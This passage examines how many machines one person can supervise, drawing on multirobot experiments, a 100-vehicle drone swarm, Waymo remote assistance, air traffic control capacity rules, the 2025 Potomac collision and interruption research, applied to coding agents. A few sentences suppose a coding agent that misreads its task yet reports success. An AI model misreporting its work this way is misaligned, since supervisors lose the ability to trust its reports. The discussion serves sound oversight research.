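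The basic formula also assumes there is always another separate task to hand out. Amelia would have enough attention for five agents if each ran for 20 minutes and needed 5 minutes of her attention, but she could start only three because her other two tickets had to wait. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation. In their early trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, where there was too little room for many of them to work, so the researchers spread them around the edge. A supervisor can likewise divide a project into independent parts, but planning this adds to the interaction time.

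The calculation also depends on failures being visible. In Olsen and Wood's maze, a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, so the researchers could treat movement as progress. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that measures of current progress "can be very wrong", because a robot may be approaching its target rapidly while driving into a dead end. A coding agent can misread its task in the first minute, work for another 19 minutes and report success. Its neglect time then appears to be 20 minutes, although it stopped making useful progress after one.

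Suppose one result in four is wrong in this way and a five-minute review never catches the error. The calculated fan-out is still five. With fixed run times, the supervisor accepts 12 results an hour, of which three are wrong. If a ten-minute review would catch every such error, the fan-out falls to three, and the supervisor reviews six results an hour and accepts four or five, all correct. Someone who counted only active agents or accepted results would prefer the five-minute review.

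The calculation also assumes that attention stays equally good all day. Five agents that each take up 20 per cent of a supervisor's time leave none for rest or other work, and the formula allows the same five minutes for the last review as for the first. Supervisors can also easily cut the interaction short with AI agents, because an agent whose work gets a careless review just starts its next task, whereas a robot that receives a careless command soon stops or goes the wrong way, which brings its operator back. Halving the review to two and a half minutes raises the fan-out from five to nine without any improvement in the agents. A person who manages nine may therefore have better agents than a colleague with five, or may be reading less of their work.

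## How many robots, drones or cars has one operator handled?

One operator has handled anywhere from less than one machine to about a hundred, depending mostly on what the operator has to do for each. At the low end, *Teams*, part of an online overview of human-robot interaction, notes that two or more people typically manage a search-and-rescue robot, and that a drone usually has a pilot and a second person for its cameras and sensors. People who steer several robots themselves tend to reach their limit at around ten. An operator can handle more by setting goals for whole groups or by only answering the machines' queries.

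### Adding robots to a search

In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people use 4, 8 or 12 robots to search for victims in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Participants set each robot's path and operated its camera. Results improved between 4 and 8 robots but got worse between 8 and 12. Workload rose with every increase in team size, and each robot achieved less. The researchers put the limit for this kind of direct control at between 8 and 12 robots, in line with earlier studies.

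Twelve robots did worse than eight, presumably because the extra four took attention that the others needed. The simplest fan-out calculation predicts only that output will level off, not drop.

The researchers also split the job, so that some participants only directed the exploration and others only worked the cameras as the robots followed set paths. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, concluded that navigation was what limited how many robots a person could control. They recommended automating the routes and leaving people to recognise the victims.

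Adding a second operator did little more than double the team. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), pairs of operators controlled 24 of the same robots. Some pairs took 12 each, and others shared all 24, as call-centre workers share incoming calls. The pairs who split the robots searched slightly larger areas but found no more victims than the pairs who shared them.

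An operator can handle more machines when the machines navigate by themselves, but there is still a limit. In another simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants scored significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and on awareness of the situation. The results suggested that performance drops markedly once an operator is busy about 70 per cent of the time. If that threshold applied to agents that each take up 20 per cent of a supervisor's time, the limit would be three agents rather than five.

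Alarms that tell operators which machine needs help have worked less well than expected. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people search for victims with six simulated robots that followed their own routes until they got stuck. A panel listing every stuck robot cut the total time stuck robots went unattended from 1,210 seconds to 933, but people found no more victims and covered no more ground than they did without alarms.

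The researchers then gave another 30 people eight robots, with faults that took different amounts of time to fix. One version of the display showed a single alarm at a time, always the one with the quickest repair. In queueing theory, that order gets the most jobs done, yet people again found no more victims. One possible explanation is that switching tasks is harder when people don't choose the next one themselves. But people using the full panel missed more victims who had appeared on camera, 15 compared with 11 when alarms came one at a time in order of arrival.

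### Giving orders to a group

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two ways of managing robots. In the sequencing style, the operator deals with each robot in turn, as the fan-out formula assumes. In the playbook style, the operator gives a high-level command to a group, and the robots work out how to carry it out together. The operator still has to choose the command, decide which robots should follow it and step in when something fails.

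Their four experiments involved 80 people but never more than three robots, so they can't show how large a group one person can direct, but they do show how the operator's work changes. In one, 11 people directed three robots that had to tag three others, and each tag needed two robots close to the target. The researchers interrupted them at random times with Tetris, during which they couldn't see or command the robots. When the robots could move as a team and change their own behaviour, people spent more of their attention on planning. With these abilities, the robots were in contact with their targets less often while the operator was attending to them, but much more often during the interruptions.

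More detailed control can also make the result worse. In another experiment, 30 people planned how three robots should cross dangerous ground to arrive at set times. One display let them change one robot's path on a map, and the software adjusted the other paths to fit. The other displays offered only arrival times, risk levels or both. The map display took more effort and led to riskier plans.

Even with only one robot to watch, people can be slower to notice a problem when the robot is more autonomous. Goodrich and colleagues asked 16 people to guide a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. When the robot could follow waypoints by itself, people took longer to notice that it had stopped than when they steered it directly. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

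### The hundred-vehicle swarm

A much larger test of group command took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army site with a mock town. It was the final field exercise of OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one of the two teams. A single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground vehicles as they searched the town for a target.

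The commander loaded a plan the team had prepared, started each phase and then ordered extra "tactics", such as surveying a particular building. Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones flew home by themselves when they had finished. The commander therefore didn't have to instruct each machine separately.

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with a firm yes, but their count of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On the day official visitors came, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the shift's total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. On the last day, 140 real vehicles stood ready, but two commanders shared them. The totals count every vehicle used during a shift rather than the number moving at once. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and the exercise's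 simulated hazards put many vehicles out of action. Other people swapped the batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the dispatch software.

To measure the commanders' workload, the researchers used sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They filled in missing measurements, including everything to do with vision, from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload, or about 3 per cent. The share varied widely between shifts. These are the shifts with one commander and a single recorded count of vehicles:

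| Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| First | 31 real | 0% |
| First | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| First | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| Second | 26 simulated | 0% |
| Second | 27 real | 2.3% |
| Second | 55 real, 25 simulated | 3.3% |
| Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |

Overload rose with the number of vehicles for the second commander but not for the first. The second commander's pattern is hard to interpret because the visitors watched the largest swarm. The plan that day was to send out every vehicle at once, and the commander reported severe stress. Adams and colleagues think the stress inflated the physical part of the workload estimate, because stress raises heart rate.

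System failures explain the commanders' worst moments better than the number of vehicles does. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the second commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a failing system. Later in the same shift, more than 100 simulated vehicles had tasks, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. The first commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles, and at one point had to pick out the simulated drones one by one, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. A commander can direct a hundred vehicles as groups, but that is far too many to direct individually when the grouping fails.

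Both commanders had also helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017. The exercise shows that experts could run missions with a swarm of this size, but nobody compared the same mission at different swarm sizes, so it's unknown at what size their performance would have started to fall.

### Why five robots can do more than ten

Whetten and colleagues suspected, after running an experiment, that an operator with spare time can sometimes get more from a small team of robots than a fully occupied operator gets from a large one. In the experiment, 48 people searched for bombs and mines, alone or in pairs. In the harder version, each person or pair had 14 robots. People in pairs directed at least 35 per cent fewer robots each than those working alone. They also answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort.

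The pairs gained little from their spare attention, however. They found 30.5 mines on average, compared with 28 for a person working alone. Most of the mines were near the entrances to buildings, and the rest were harder to find. The researchers therefore used a computer model to estimate what spare attention could achieve when there was more to gain from it.

In the model, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator attends to it and falls steadily when the operator stops. An operator working at full capacity returns to each robot just as its performance reaches the minimum. An operator with time to spare can return earlier or stay longer, so each robot spends more time working well. With settings that gave a fan-out of ten, the team's total performance peaked at five robots, half the operator's capacity. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten,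 even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent to account for communication.

The best level of 50 per cent depends on the model's settings, as Whetten and colleagues acknowledge. Those settings favour spare capacity. In the model, a robot that gets only the minimum attention never exceeds a tenth of its possible performance, so extra attention can improve it enormously. A coding agent halfway through a clear and simple task would gain little from a check, but one that has misread its instructions would gain a lot, because the supervisor could stop it before it built anything on the mistake. The value of a supervisor's spare time therefore depends on how often the agents go wrong and whether checking on them would reveal it.

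### One remote assistant for 43 robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers every day with about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, as of 17 February 2026. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

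The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that its assistants "provide advice only when requested" by the car's driving system. The assistants therefore don't watch 43 cars each. The car can reject their advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A news aggregator's summary, Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, adds that the assistants don't passively monitor live video, and that Waymo claims the car resolves most of its requests before a person responds.

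A specially trained US team handles crashes, talks to the police and arranges towing. The team can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at two miles an hour, according to Particle News. Waymo told Markey that its staff had never used remote control to move a robotaxi on US roads, Interaksyon reports. The count of 70 includes the US team, so slightly fewer than 70 people are available to answer ordinary questions.

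Rides are a better measure of each assistant's load than fleet size, since some cars may be parked or charging. Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock, that is about 34 rides per assistant per hour. If rides needed an average of 75 seconds of help, the assistants would be busy about 70 per cent of the time, the level at which performance dropped in the missile simulation. Waymo's staffing is therefore comfortable only if most rides need little or no help. Requests can also arrive together, for instance when a road closes, so the average help per ride would need to be lower still.

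In February 2026, Senator Markey questioned seven companies about the remote assistance they give their cars. Markey's office (2026) found that the delay between cars and remote operators varied by company, and concluded that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad, according to Particle News. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office thinks a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that. Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry, Axios reports.

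He also planned a bill with standards for remote operators' locations and qualifications, connection delay and what companies must report. The list doesn't include a maximum number of cars per person. Senator Markey's office argues in its report that safeguards should depend on how autonomous the cars are, and be much stricter for cars with no human driver on board. A fixed ratio would fit poorly with that approach, because the same 43 cars could produce a few simple questions an hour or far more than one person could answer.

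### From robotaxis to coding agents

A coding agent usually needs much more of a person's time than a robotaxi. A supervisor who spends five minutes on each result can review at most 12 an hour, compared with Waymo's 34 rides for each hour of an assistant's time. Navigation limited how many simulated search robots one person could handle, but coding agents already do much of their own navigation. Making them better at it would raise the number of agents per person only to a limited extent, because the supervisor would still have to judge the results, which is slow.

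The questions also differ in scope. A car's question usually concerns the road around it, so an assistant who has never seen that car can answer it, and nobody has to review the trip afterward. Amelia's agent asked whether one failed record should stop the whole import. Answering that required knowing what the product was for, so a pool of assistants would have had to learn about the project first. High ratios are easier to reach when any available person can handle any request, which isn't the case for much of a developer's fleet.

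Coding agents can wait for a person more safely than drones or cars can. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, warn that drones waiting for their operator could lead to a system failure. A missile in flight cannot wait at all, and a small drone can wait only until its battery runs low. A robotaxi can often stop, though it may block the road. An agent that has paused with a question about unreleased code can usually wait overnight without doing any harm, so its supervisor can let requests queue.

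That advantage applies only if the machine stops when it should. TechYes (2026) lists several safety incidents related to remote agents, including one in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus in Austin, Texas. A coding agent that misreads its task and reports success would not ask for help, so a supervisor who only answered requests would miss the mistake.

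## How does air traffic control decide that a controller has enough?

Air traffic managers set a threshold for the number of aircraft in each controller's airspace, forecast traffic hours ahead, and act before it gets too heavy. Each block of airspace, called a sector, has one controller or a small team, who keep the aircraft apart, instruct pilots by radio and hand each aircraft over to the next sector as it leaves. A sector's capacity is the most traffic its controllers can handle safely in a given period. ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), a draft guide from the UN's civil aviation agency, treats controller workload as the main influence on capacity in busy airspace.

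Managers express a sector's capacity either as an entry count, the number of aircraft that may enter in a period (usually an hour), or as an occupancy count, the number that may be in the sector at once. If 60 aircraft enter in an hour and each stays for ten minutes, the sector holds ten on average. But if 20 of the 60 arrive within the same ten minutes, the controller has 20 at once, even though the hourly count is still 60. A supervisor has the same problem when many agents stop at the same time.

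### The Monitor Alert Parameter

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, calls its number for each sector the Monitor Alert Parameter. For over 20 years, staff took it from a table. Under FAA's *Section 8. Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014), they worked out how long aircraft spent in the sector on average, using traffic from 7am to 7pm, Monday to Friday, and looked up the matching number. These are some of the rows:

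| Average time in the sector | Aircraft at once |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 |
| 6 minutes | 10 |
| 9 minutes | 15 |
| 11 minutes | 18 |
| 12 minutes or more | 18 |

According to ICAO, the method assumes that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes. At that limit, the controller has 36 seconds for each aircraft (900 seconds ÷ 25). If each aircraft takes six minutes to cross the sector, ten are there at once (360 seconds ÷ 36).

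This is the same calculation as fan-out, and it also leaves the controller no spare time. Each aircraft takes up 10 per cent of the controller's time while it is in the sector, so ten take up all of it. The accuracy of the 36-second figure depends on the assumption about 25 aircraft, because it was calculated by dividing by that number, not by timing controllers at work.

The last row of the table departs from the fan-out formula. A 12-minute crossing should allow 20 aircraft, but the table stops at 18 because the method also assumes that no sector should hold more than that at once. This limits how many aircraft one controller should have, however little time each needs. The fan-out formula has no such limit, so an agent that ran for ten hours and then needed five minutes of attention would have a fan-out of 121.

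Exceeding the number triggers a warning, but the traffic may still go ahead. Under the FAA's current rules, *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, each facility's traffic managers watch a forecast at least one hour ahead, and preferably one and a half to two and a half hours. After a red alert, they must work out the likely effect, tell the controllers' area and recommend what to do. A yellow alert requires this only if their analysis shows that abnormal conditions will reduce the service the sector can give. The traffic managers keep a record of every red alert for 45 days, including any action they took.

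The 2014 edition advised acting about an hour before the busy period, and mainly when traffic would stay at or above the number for more than about five minutes. The five-minute condition was sensible. As *New Ways of Looking at Sector Demand and Sector Alerts* (2011) points out, the software flagged a whole 15-minute period if the forecast exceeded the number in any single minute, and one busy minute is a poor guide to the controllers' workload over the other 14.

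To change a sector's baseline number, the traffic managers and representatives of the controllers who work that airspace must agree and record their reasons. Staff can also adjust the number during the day for storms, turbulence or broken equipment, as long as they tell the national command centre. If the same sector keeps triggering alerts, the facility has to look for a lasting fix, such as redrawing the sector. If it can't solve the problem, it refers the matter to a regional office, which must send a draft plan to the command centre within 60 days.

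### Why the number of aircraft is a poor guide

Ten aircraft cruising on parallel routes need much less attention than ten climbing and descending through one another's paths. In *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), the FAA announced that it would drop the 1995 table because it ignored such differences between sectors and changes in a sector's workload over time.

Researchers use the term "dynamic density" for measures that combine the number of aircraft with the features that make them hard to handle, such as changes of height and converging paths. The FAA's replacement method, which it developed with the research organisation MITRE, uses a similar idea. According to ICAO, analysts list the controller's tasks, including accepting an aircraft, scanning the display, coordinating with other sectors and keeping aircraft apart. They estimate how long each takes and add up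 the times for every 15-minute period. The threshold is 90 per cent of the period, or 810 seconds out of 900.

They then sort the traffic by whether aircraft are cruising, changing height or being delayed, and by how much work it takes to keep them apart. Each type gets its own number. In ICAO's sample sector, the number is 22 for cruising aircraft that need little work to keep apart, and 17 for delayed aircraft that need a lot. The average, weighted by how often each type occurs, is 20.

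A single baseline of 20 is therefore three aircraft too high during the sector's hardest traffic, unless someone temporarily lowers it. That traffic occurs only about 2 per cent of the time in the sample, but a warning would be most useful then. The number for each traffic type also depends on the highest count observed with that type, so it partly reflects what controllers have coped with before, possibly with little margin.

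It is harder to establish whether such models predict overload. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes field and laboratory work that checked how many of a controller's tasks MITRE's model covered and set the model's values. This work makes the task times more realistic, but it doesn't test whether controllers make more mistakes above the threshold. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, tried a measure of moment-to-moment workload. Its *Hourly Entry Count versus Occupancy Count Relationship* reports that regulating traffic on a single workload indicator seemed difficult, and that its researchers turned to studying what makes traffic complex.

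The number of agents is likely to be a poor guide for the same reasons. Three agents changing the same file can need more attention than six on separate projects, because the supervisor has to check each change and also how the changes fit together.

### The European method

EUROCONTROL calculates capacity by simulating a day's flights and adding up the work they would create for controllers. Russo traces one flight through two sectors in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*. When the flight enters a sector, the simulated controller answers the pilot's first call, reads the flight's details and searches for conflicts with other aircraft. When the flight descends, the controller clears the descent and checks the height. Each task is assigned an average time, and the controller's workload is the sum of these times over an hour.

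A sector reaches its capacity when these tasks take up 70 per cent of the hour, or 42 minutes. The other 30 per cent is for general monitoring of the radar screen, recovery and anything else that the simulation can't link to a particular event. A load of 54 to 69 per cent counts as heavy. At least two working controllers from each unit help to correct the simulated routes, tasks and procedures. Analysts normally average 25 runs in which arrival times and aircraft performance vary. In the simulations, similar numbers of aircraft can produce quite different workloads at different times of day, so entry counts can mislead.

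Europe's 70 per cent threshold may not be stricter than the FAA's 90 per cent, because the American model counts scanning as a task, while the European one leaves general monitoring in the remaining 30 per cent. A controller at Europe's limit is therefore busy for more than the 42 minutes an hour counted as tasks, so the European threshold gives little support to the 70 per cent figure from the missile simulation.

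ICAO accepts that there is no universal rule, and the methods can produce very different limits. In its example of Brazil's method, an aircraft spends 12 minutes in the sector and needs six radio exchanges of nine seconds each, or 54 seconds in total. The controller is available for only 60 per cent of the 12 minutes, so the limit is eight aircraft. The old American table gave a limit of 18 for the same 12 minutes.

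For day-to-day control, European traffic managers often rely on occupancy counts, which software updates about once a minute. Simulations inform the limit, but according to *Occupancy Peak Estimation from Sector Geometry*, managers still set the thresholds using their judgement and experience, and adjust them after hearing from controllers.

A supervisor of agents could at least copy air traffic control's practice of leaving part of each hour unfilled. If each review takes five minutes, a person who fills 70 per cent of the hour would finish eight reviews instead of 12. The other 18 minutes would be free for noticing a stalled agent, dealing with a difficult result or resting.

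### When the forecast is too high

The basic rule in *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* is that traffic managers open another sector or restrict the flow when forecast traffic exceeds capacity. Splitting a sector gives each controller fewer aircraft, but the two then have to coordinate across the new boundary. A second person can also join the first controller, for instance to watch the display while the first talks to pilots. To restrict the flow, managers hold flights on the ground, reroute them or require more distance between aircraft.

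These measures work only if the people upstream follow them. Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport had a limit of 67 scheduled flights an hour. Some airlines bunched their flights within the permitted blocks, so the airport sometimes handled 80 or more takeoffs and landings in an hour (Soper, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The tower also routinely got less space between arriving aircraft than it had asked for.

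There was also pressure not to lower the limit. In 2023, the facility that directs aircraft towards the airport asked to cut the maximum arrival rate for northbound landings in good weather from 36 an hour to 32. A tower manager later told investigators that district management had called the request "too political". After the collision in January 2025, the FAA cut the rate to 30. This history comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

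Controllers who can't reduce the traffic may change how they work so that each aircraft takes less of their time. At Washington, they commonly moved arrivals from the busy main runway to a shorter one, runway 33. They also relied on helicopter pilots to see nearby planes and keep clear of them. Once a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft, the controller can approve this "visual separation" and attend to something else. A former tower manager estimated that the tower separated helicopters from planes this way 99 per cent of the time.

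Such changes let one person handle more aircraft, but they pass some of the checking to someone else. An experienced Army instructor admitted to the NTSB that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, because he might otherwise have had to wait and was confident he would see it soon. The controller's workload would have looked manageable whether or not the instructor had seen the traffic.

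### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near the airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. One controller was directing both the planes at the runways and the helicopters passing through, because the tower had combined the two positions more than five hours earlier. The tower's rules on combining them had loosened. Soper notes that under the 2016 rules the helicopter position "must be open", but by 2024 it should "normally" be separate. The supervisor decided whether to combine the positions and was supposed to consider traffic, weather, staffing and several other factors.

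The NTSB reconstructed the controller's workload from radar and radio recordings. About 13 minutes before the collision, he was handling ten aircraft and, he later said, "starting to become a little overwhelmed". He thought about asking for the positions to be split, but a helicopter left and the traffic became manageable again. His load then rose from eight aircraft seven minutes before the collision to 12 aircraft 90 seconds before it. His radio transmissions increased from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes, and exchanges with aircraft took up 60 per cent of the last two minutes.

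The sixty per cent covers only the talking. He also had to scan the runways and the radar display, decide what each aircraft should do next, and remember the aircraft he wasn't speaking to, which were half of the total in the last two minutes.

Earlier, he had asked the jet to switch to runway 33, because arrivals on the main runway were too close together and other planes were waiting to take off. The new approach crossed the helicopter's route. The helicopter crew twice reported seeing the jet and asked to keep clear of it themselves, and he approved both requests. He meant to warn the jet about the helicopter but had not yet done so when an automatic conflict alert sounded, less than half a minute before the collision. Wilson (2026), another presentation of the board's findings, reports that such alerts were common at the airport and were presented in the same way however serious the conflict.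 Developers have the same complaint about agents that raise trivial and urgent questions in the same way.

The tower had enough people on duty to split the positions. The board found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents about how or when a controller should ask for relief. The controller said he would have asked if he had received two more helicopters. But the number of aircraft he was handling rose from eight to 12 in the last seven minutes, with a net increase of only one helicopter, and by then he was too busy to reconsider. A person's own sense of overload is a poor trigger for asking for help when the load can rise this fast, because deciding to ask also takes attention.

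The supervisor had no aircraft to direct, yet he missed the increase and later recalled only one helicopter at a time. He had been in that role for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert as a result, and complacent. It cites a simulation by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on task. Under the union agreement, controllers shouldn't work for more than two hours without a break, but the agreement didn't cover supervisors. Giving someone fewer aircraft is therefore not enough to keep them attentive. A developer who checks on a fleet of agents that rarely needs help could also fail to notice when it does.

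The collision does not show that 12 aircraft are too many for one controller. AVweb reports that the board blamed it primarily on placing the helicopter route so close to the runway's approach path, and on several organisations' failure to deal with known risks. The board also concluded that the positions should have been separate given the traffic, and that combining them had harmed the controller's performance. But it said only that a separate helicopter controller "might" have given the helicopter a better warning.

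### How far the precedent fits agents

Limiting how many new agents start could keep a supervisor from being overloaded, much as holding flights at the gate does for a controller whose sector is full. A waiting flight needs almost no attention from that controller, and a ticket that no agent has started needs none from the supervisor.

Forecasting carries over less well to agents. Traffic managers have flight plans and know roughly when each aircraft will reach a sector, but agents' run times are much less predictable. A supervisor could limit the number of unfinished sessions but would struggle to predict that six results will arrive at three o'clock.

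Sharing the load is also harder with agents. Controllers follow standard procedures and must qualify for each position. The controller in the Washington collision transferred to the tower in October 2022 and wasn't certified for both of the jobs he was doing until May 2024. To stay current, controllers there must work at least an hour a month on each position and eight hours in total. That training allows a colleague to take over half the traffic at short notice. A developer who took over half of Amelia's sessions wouldn't have that preparation.

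Air traffic control also has a shared measure of danger. Near the Washington airport, standard radar separation would have required the jet and the helicopter to be at least one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Anyone with the radar data can check whether two aircraft were closer than that, so managers can count the lapses and see whether they become more common as traffic grows. There is no comparable standard for telling a safe code change from a dangerous one. A failed test reveals some mistakes, but a supervisor who overlooks a wrong assumption may not find out for months, if at all. Companies could count each person's agents as easily as the FAA counts aircraft, but they would have much less evidence for setting a limit.

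## What does it cost to switch between sessions?

The basic fan-out formula counts the time a supervisor spends on each agent, but not the time spent moving from one agent to the next. That move can take a fraction of a second or several minutes, depending on how much the supervisor has forgotten and how much has changed. The 2026 studies of people who work with agents mostly report how disruptive switching feels, so estimates in minutes have to draw on research into other kinds of work.

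Psychologists use the term "switch cost" for the time and accuracy a person loses when moving from one task to another. In a typical test, people see a digit and say either whether it is odd or whether it is greater than five. Just after the question changes, they answer a few tenths of a second more slowly and make more mistakes. They already know both rules, so the test measures little more than the time it takes to switch between them.

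The resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and taking the first useful action on it. In simple experiments it lasts a second or two, and people spend most of that time remembering what to do next.

Amelia has more to do when she returns to her retry agent after reviewing the empty-list screen. She has to recall how the import program should behave, read what the agent has done since she left, and work out how her answer would affect the tests. This can take minutes.

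### How an interrupted task fades

Much of the research on resuming interrupted tasks builds on the theory in Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for goals* (2002). They argued that goals are ordinary memories, whereas earlier theories often treated them as a stack, in which finishing the top goal reveals the next, still intact. A goal's level of activation rises when a person uses the goal and fades when they stop, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Because old goals fade gradually, a suspended goal has to compete with other recent ones. Once it is weaker than they are, the person is more likely to recall one of them instead.

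A cue can restore the suspended goal only if it is present both when the person leaves the task, so that the cue and the goal become linked, and when they return. A half-typed reply that is still on the screen can serve as a cue, but a message that arrived in the meantime can't, because it wasn't there when the person left.

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested how quickly goals fade from memory. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the screen switched for 3, 8 or 13 seconds to a different task, in which they followed a moving aeroplane with the mouse. After returning to the recorder, the students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their next click, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without interruptions. Interruptions delayed the next click by about 0.6 seconds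 on average, and longer ones delayed it more.

A further experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The average lag closely followed a logarithmic curve:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds)

This gives about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 after 13 seconds and 1.8 after 58. Most of the increase comes early, and the researchers think the curve begins to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Mistakes also rose, from 2 per cent of returns after the shortest interruptions to 10 per cent after the longest. Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions of more than a minute, but a supervisor may be away from a session for 20 minutes.

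People also took longer to resume a task when Monk and colleagues made the interruption more demanding, which fits the idea that they had less chance to keep rehearsing what they had been doing. Hodgetts and Jones found the same pattern with a planning puzzle in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, and argued that the usual slowdown from switching tasks couldn't explain it. Reviewing another agent's code is demanding, so it probably leaves little room for rehearsal.

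Monk found in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance* that interruptions kept affecting people's work even after they had resumed it.

### Returning to complicated work

Parnin and Rugaber (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers started editing within a minute of returning to work in only about a tenth of the sessions, and they edited without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7 per cent. Some of that looking was probably necessary anyway, so the interruption doesn't account for all of the delay.

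The task a person has just left can also interfere with the next one, an effect Leroy (2009) called "attention residue". In two experiments, people found it hard to stop thinking about a task they had left unfinished, and did worse on the one that followed. They moved on best when they had finished the earlier task under time pressure, which seems to have helped them let go of it; finishing alone was not enough. A developer who leaves a change half-read to respond to another session is therefore likely to still be thinking about the first session while working on the second.

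### Where the "23 minutes" comes from

The most familiar claim about interruptions is that people need 23 minutes to regain their focus. *23 Minutes to regain focus* (NZ Skeptics, 2023) found this figure repeated on many websites and credited to a 2008 paper by Gloria Mark, who studies how people work with computers. But that paper describes a laboratory experiment in which interrupted people finished their email work faster and felt more stressed.

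Mark gave the figure in an interview with Gallup about a different study. Researchers shadowed 36 managers, financial analysts, software developers, engineers and project leaders for three days and timed their activities to the second. On average, people switched projects every ten and a half minutes, and they caused about 44 per cent of the interruptions themselves. They returned to 81.9 per cent of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they usually worked on about two other tasks.

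The 23 minutes is therefore how long people stayed away from the interrupted work. Two other tasks at ten and a half minutes each would account for about 21 of those minutes. This check is rough, because the averages may cover different sets of events, but it suggests that recovering concentration took up little of the interval. Mark did think that getting reoriented took effort, partly because new windows and papers had covered up the old work, but the 23-minute figure doesn't measure that effort. The figure has also changed in retelling, and an interviewer for the University of California quoted it to Mark as 25 minutes.

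### Why agent sessions are harder to return to

In Monk and colleagues' experiments, the video recorder stayed exactly as the students had left it, and the program gave them a cue by putting the mouse pointer back in its old position. An agent session, by contrast, keeps changing while its supervisor is away. If Amelia turns away while the paging agent is rewriting how the list loads, she may return 20 minutes later to find that it has finished that, edited two other files and run the tests. Her memory of the session is accurate but out of date, and the text she was reading has scrolled off the screen.

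Resumption lag is a poor measure of this kind of return. Amelia could type "continue" within two seconds of opening the window without understanding anything that happened while she was away, and the short lag would make the switch look efficient.

Agent sessions also tend to look alike. Several terminal windows with the same layout and similar scrolling text offer few distinctive cues. On Altmann and Trafton's account, a supervisor's recent goals for the other sessions compete with the one they need now. Giving each session a distinct name or a fixed place on the screen should therefore help.

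Supervisors often can't choose when to switch, because an agent asks its question when it gets stuck. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One said it was easier to change tasks "when your mind naturally goes to the other task" than when told to. Another difficulty was not knowing how long a wait would last. The same person said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

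The researchers then logged what 16 people did while an agent built a small web tool or generated a video for them. With the ordinary interface, half the waits lasted 76 seconds or less, and people left the agent's browser tab during 26 of the 56 waits. Six of the 16, including one who said "your vigilance is everywhere," described an extra interruption when they had to stop whatever else they were doing to check on the agent.

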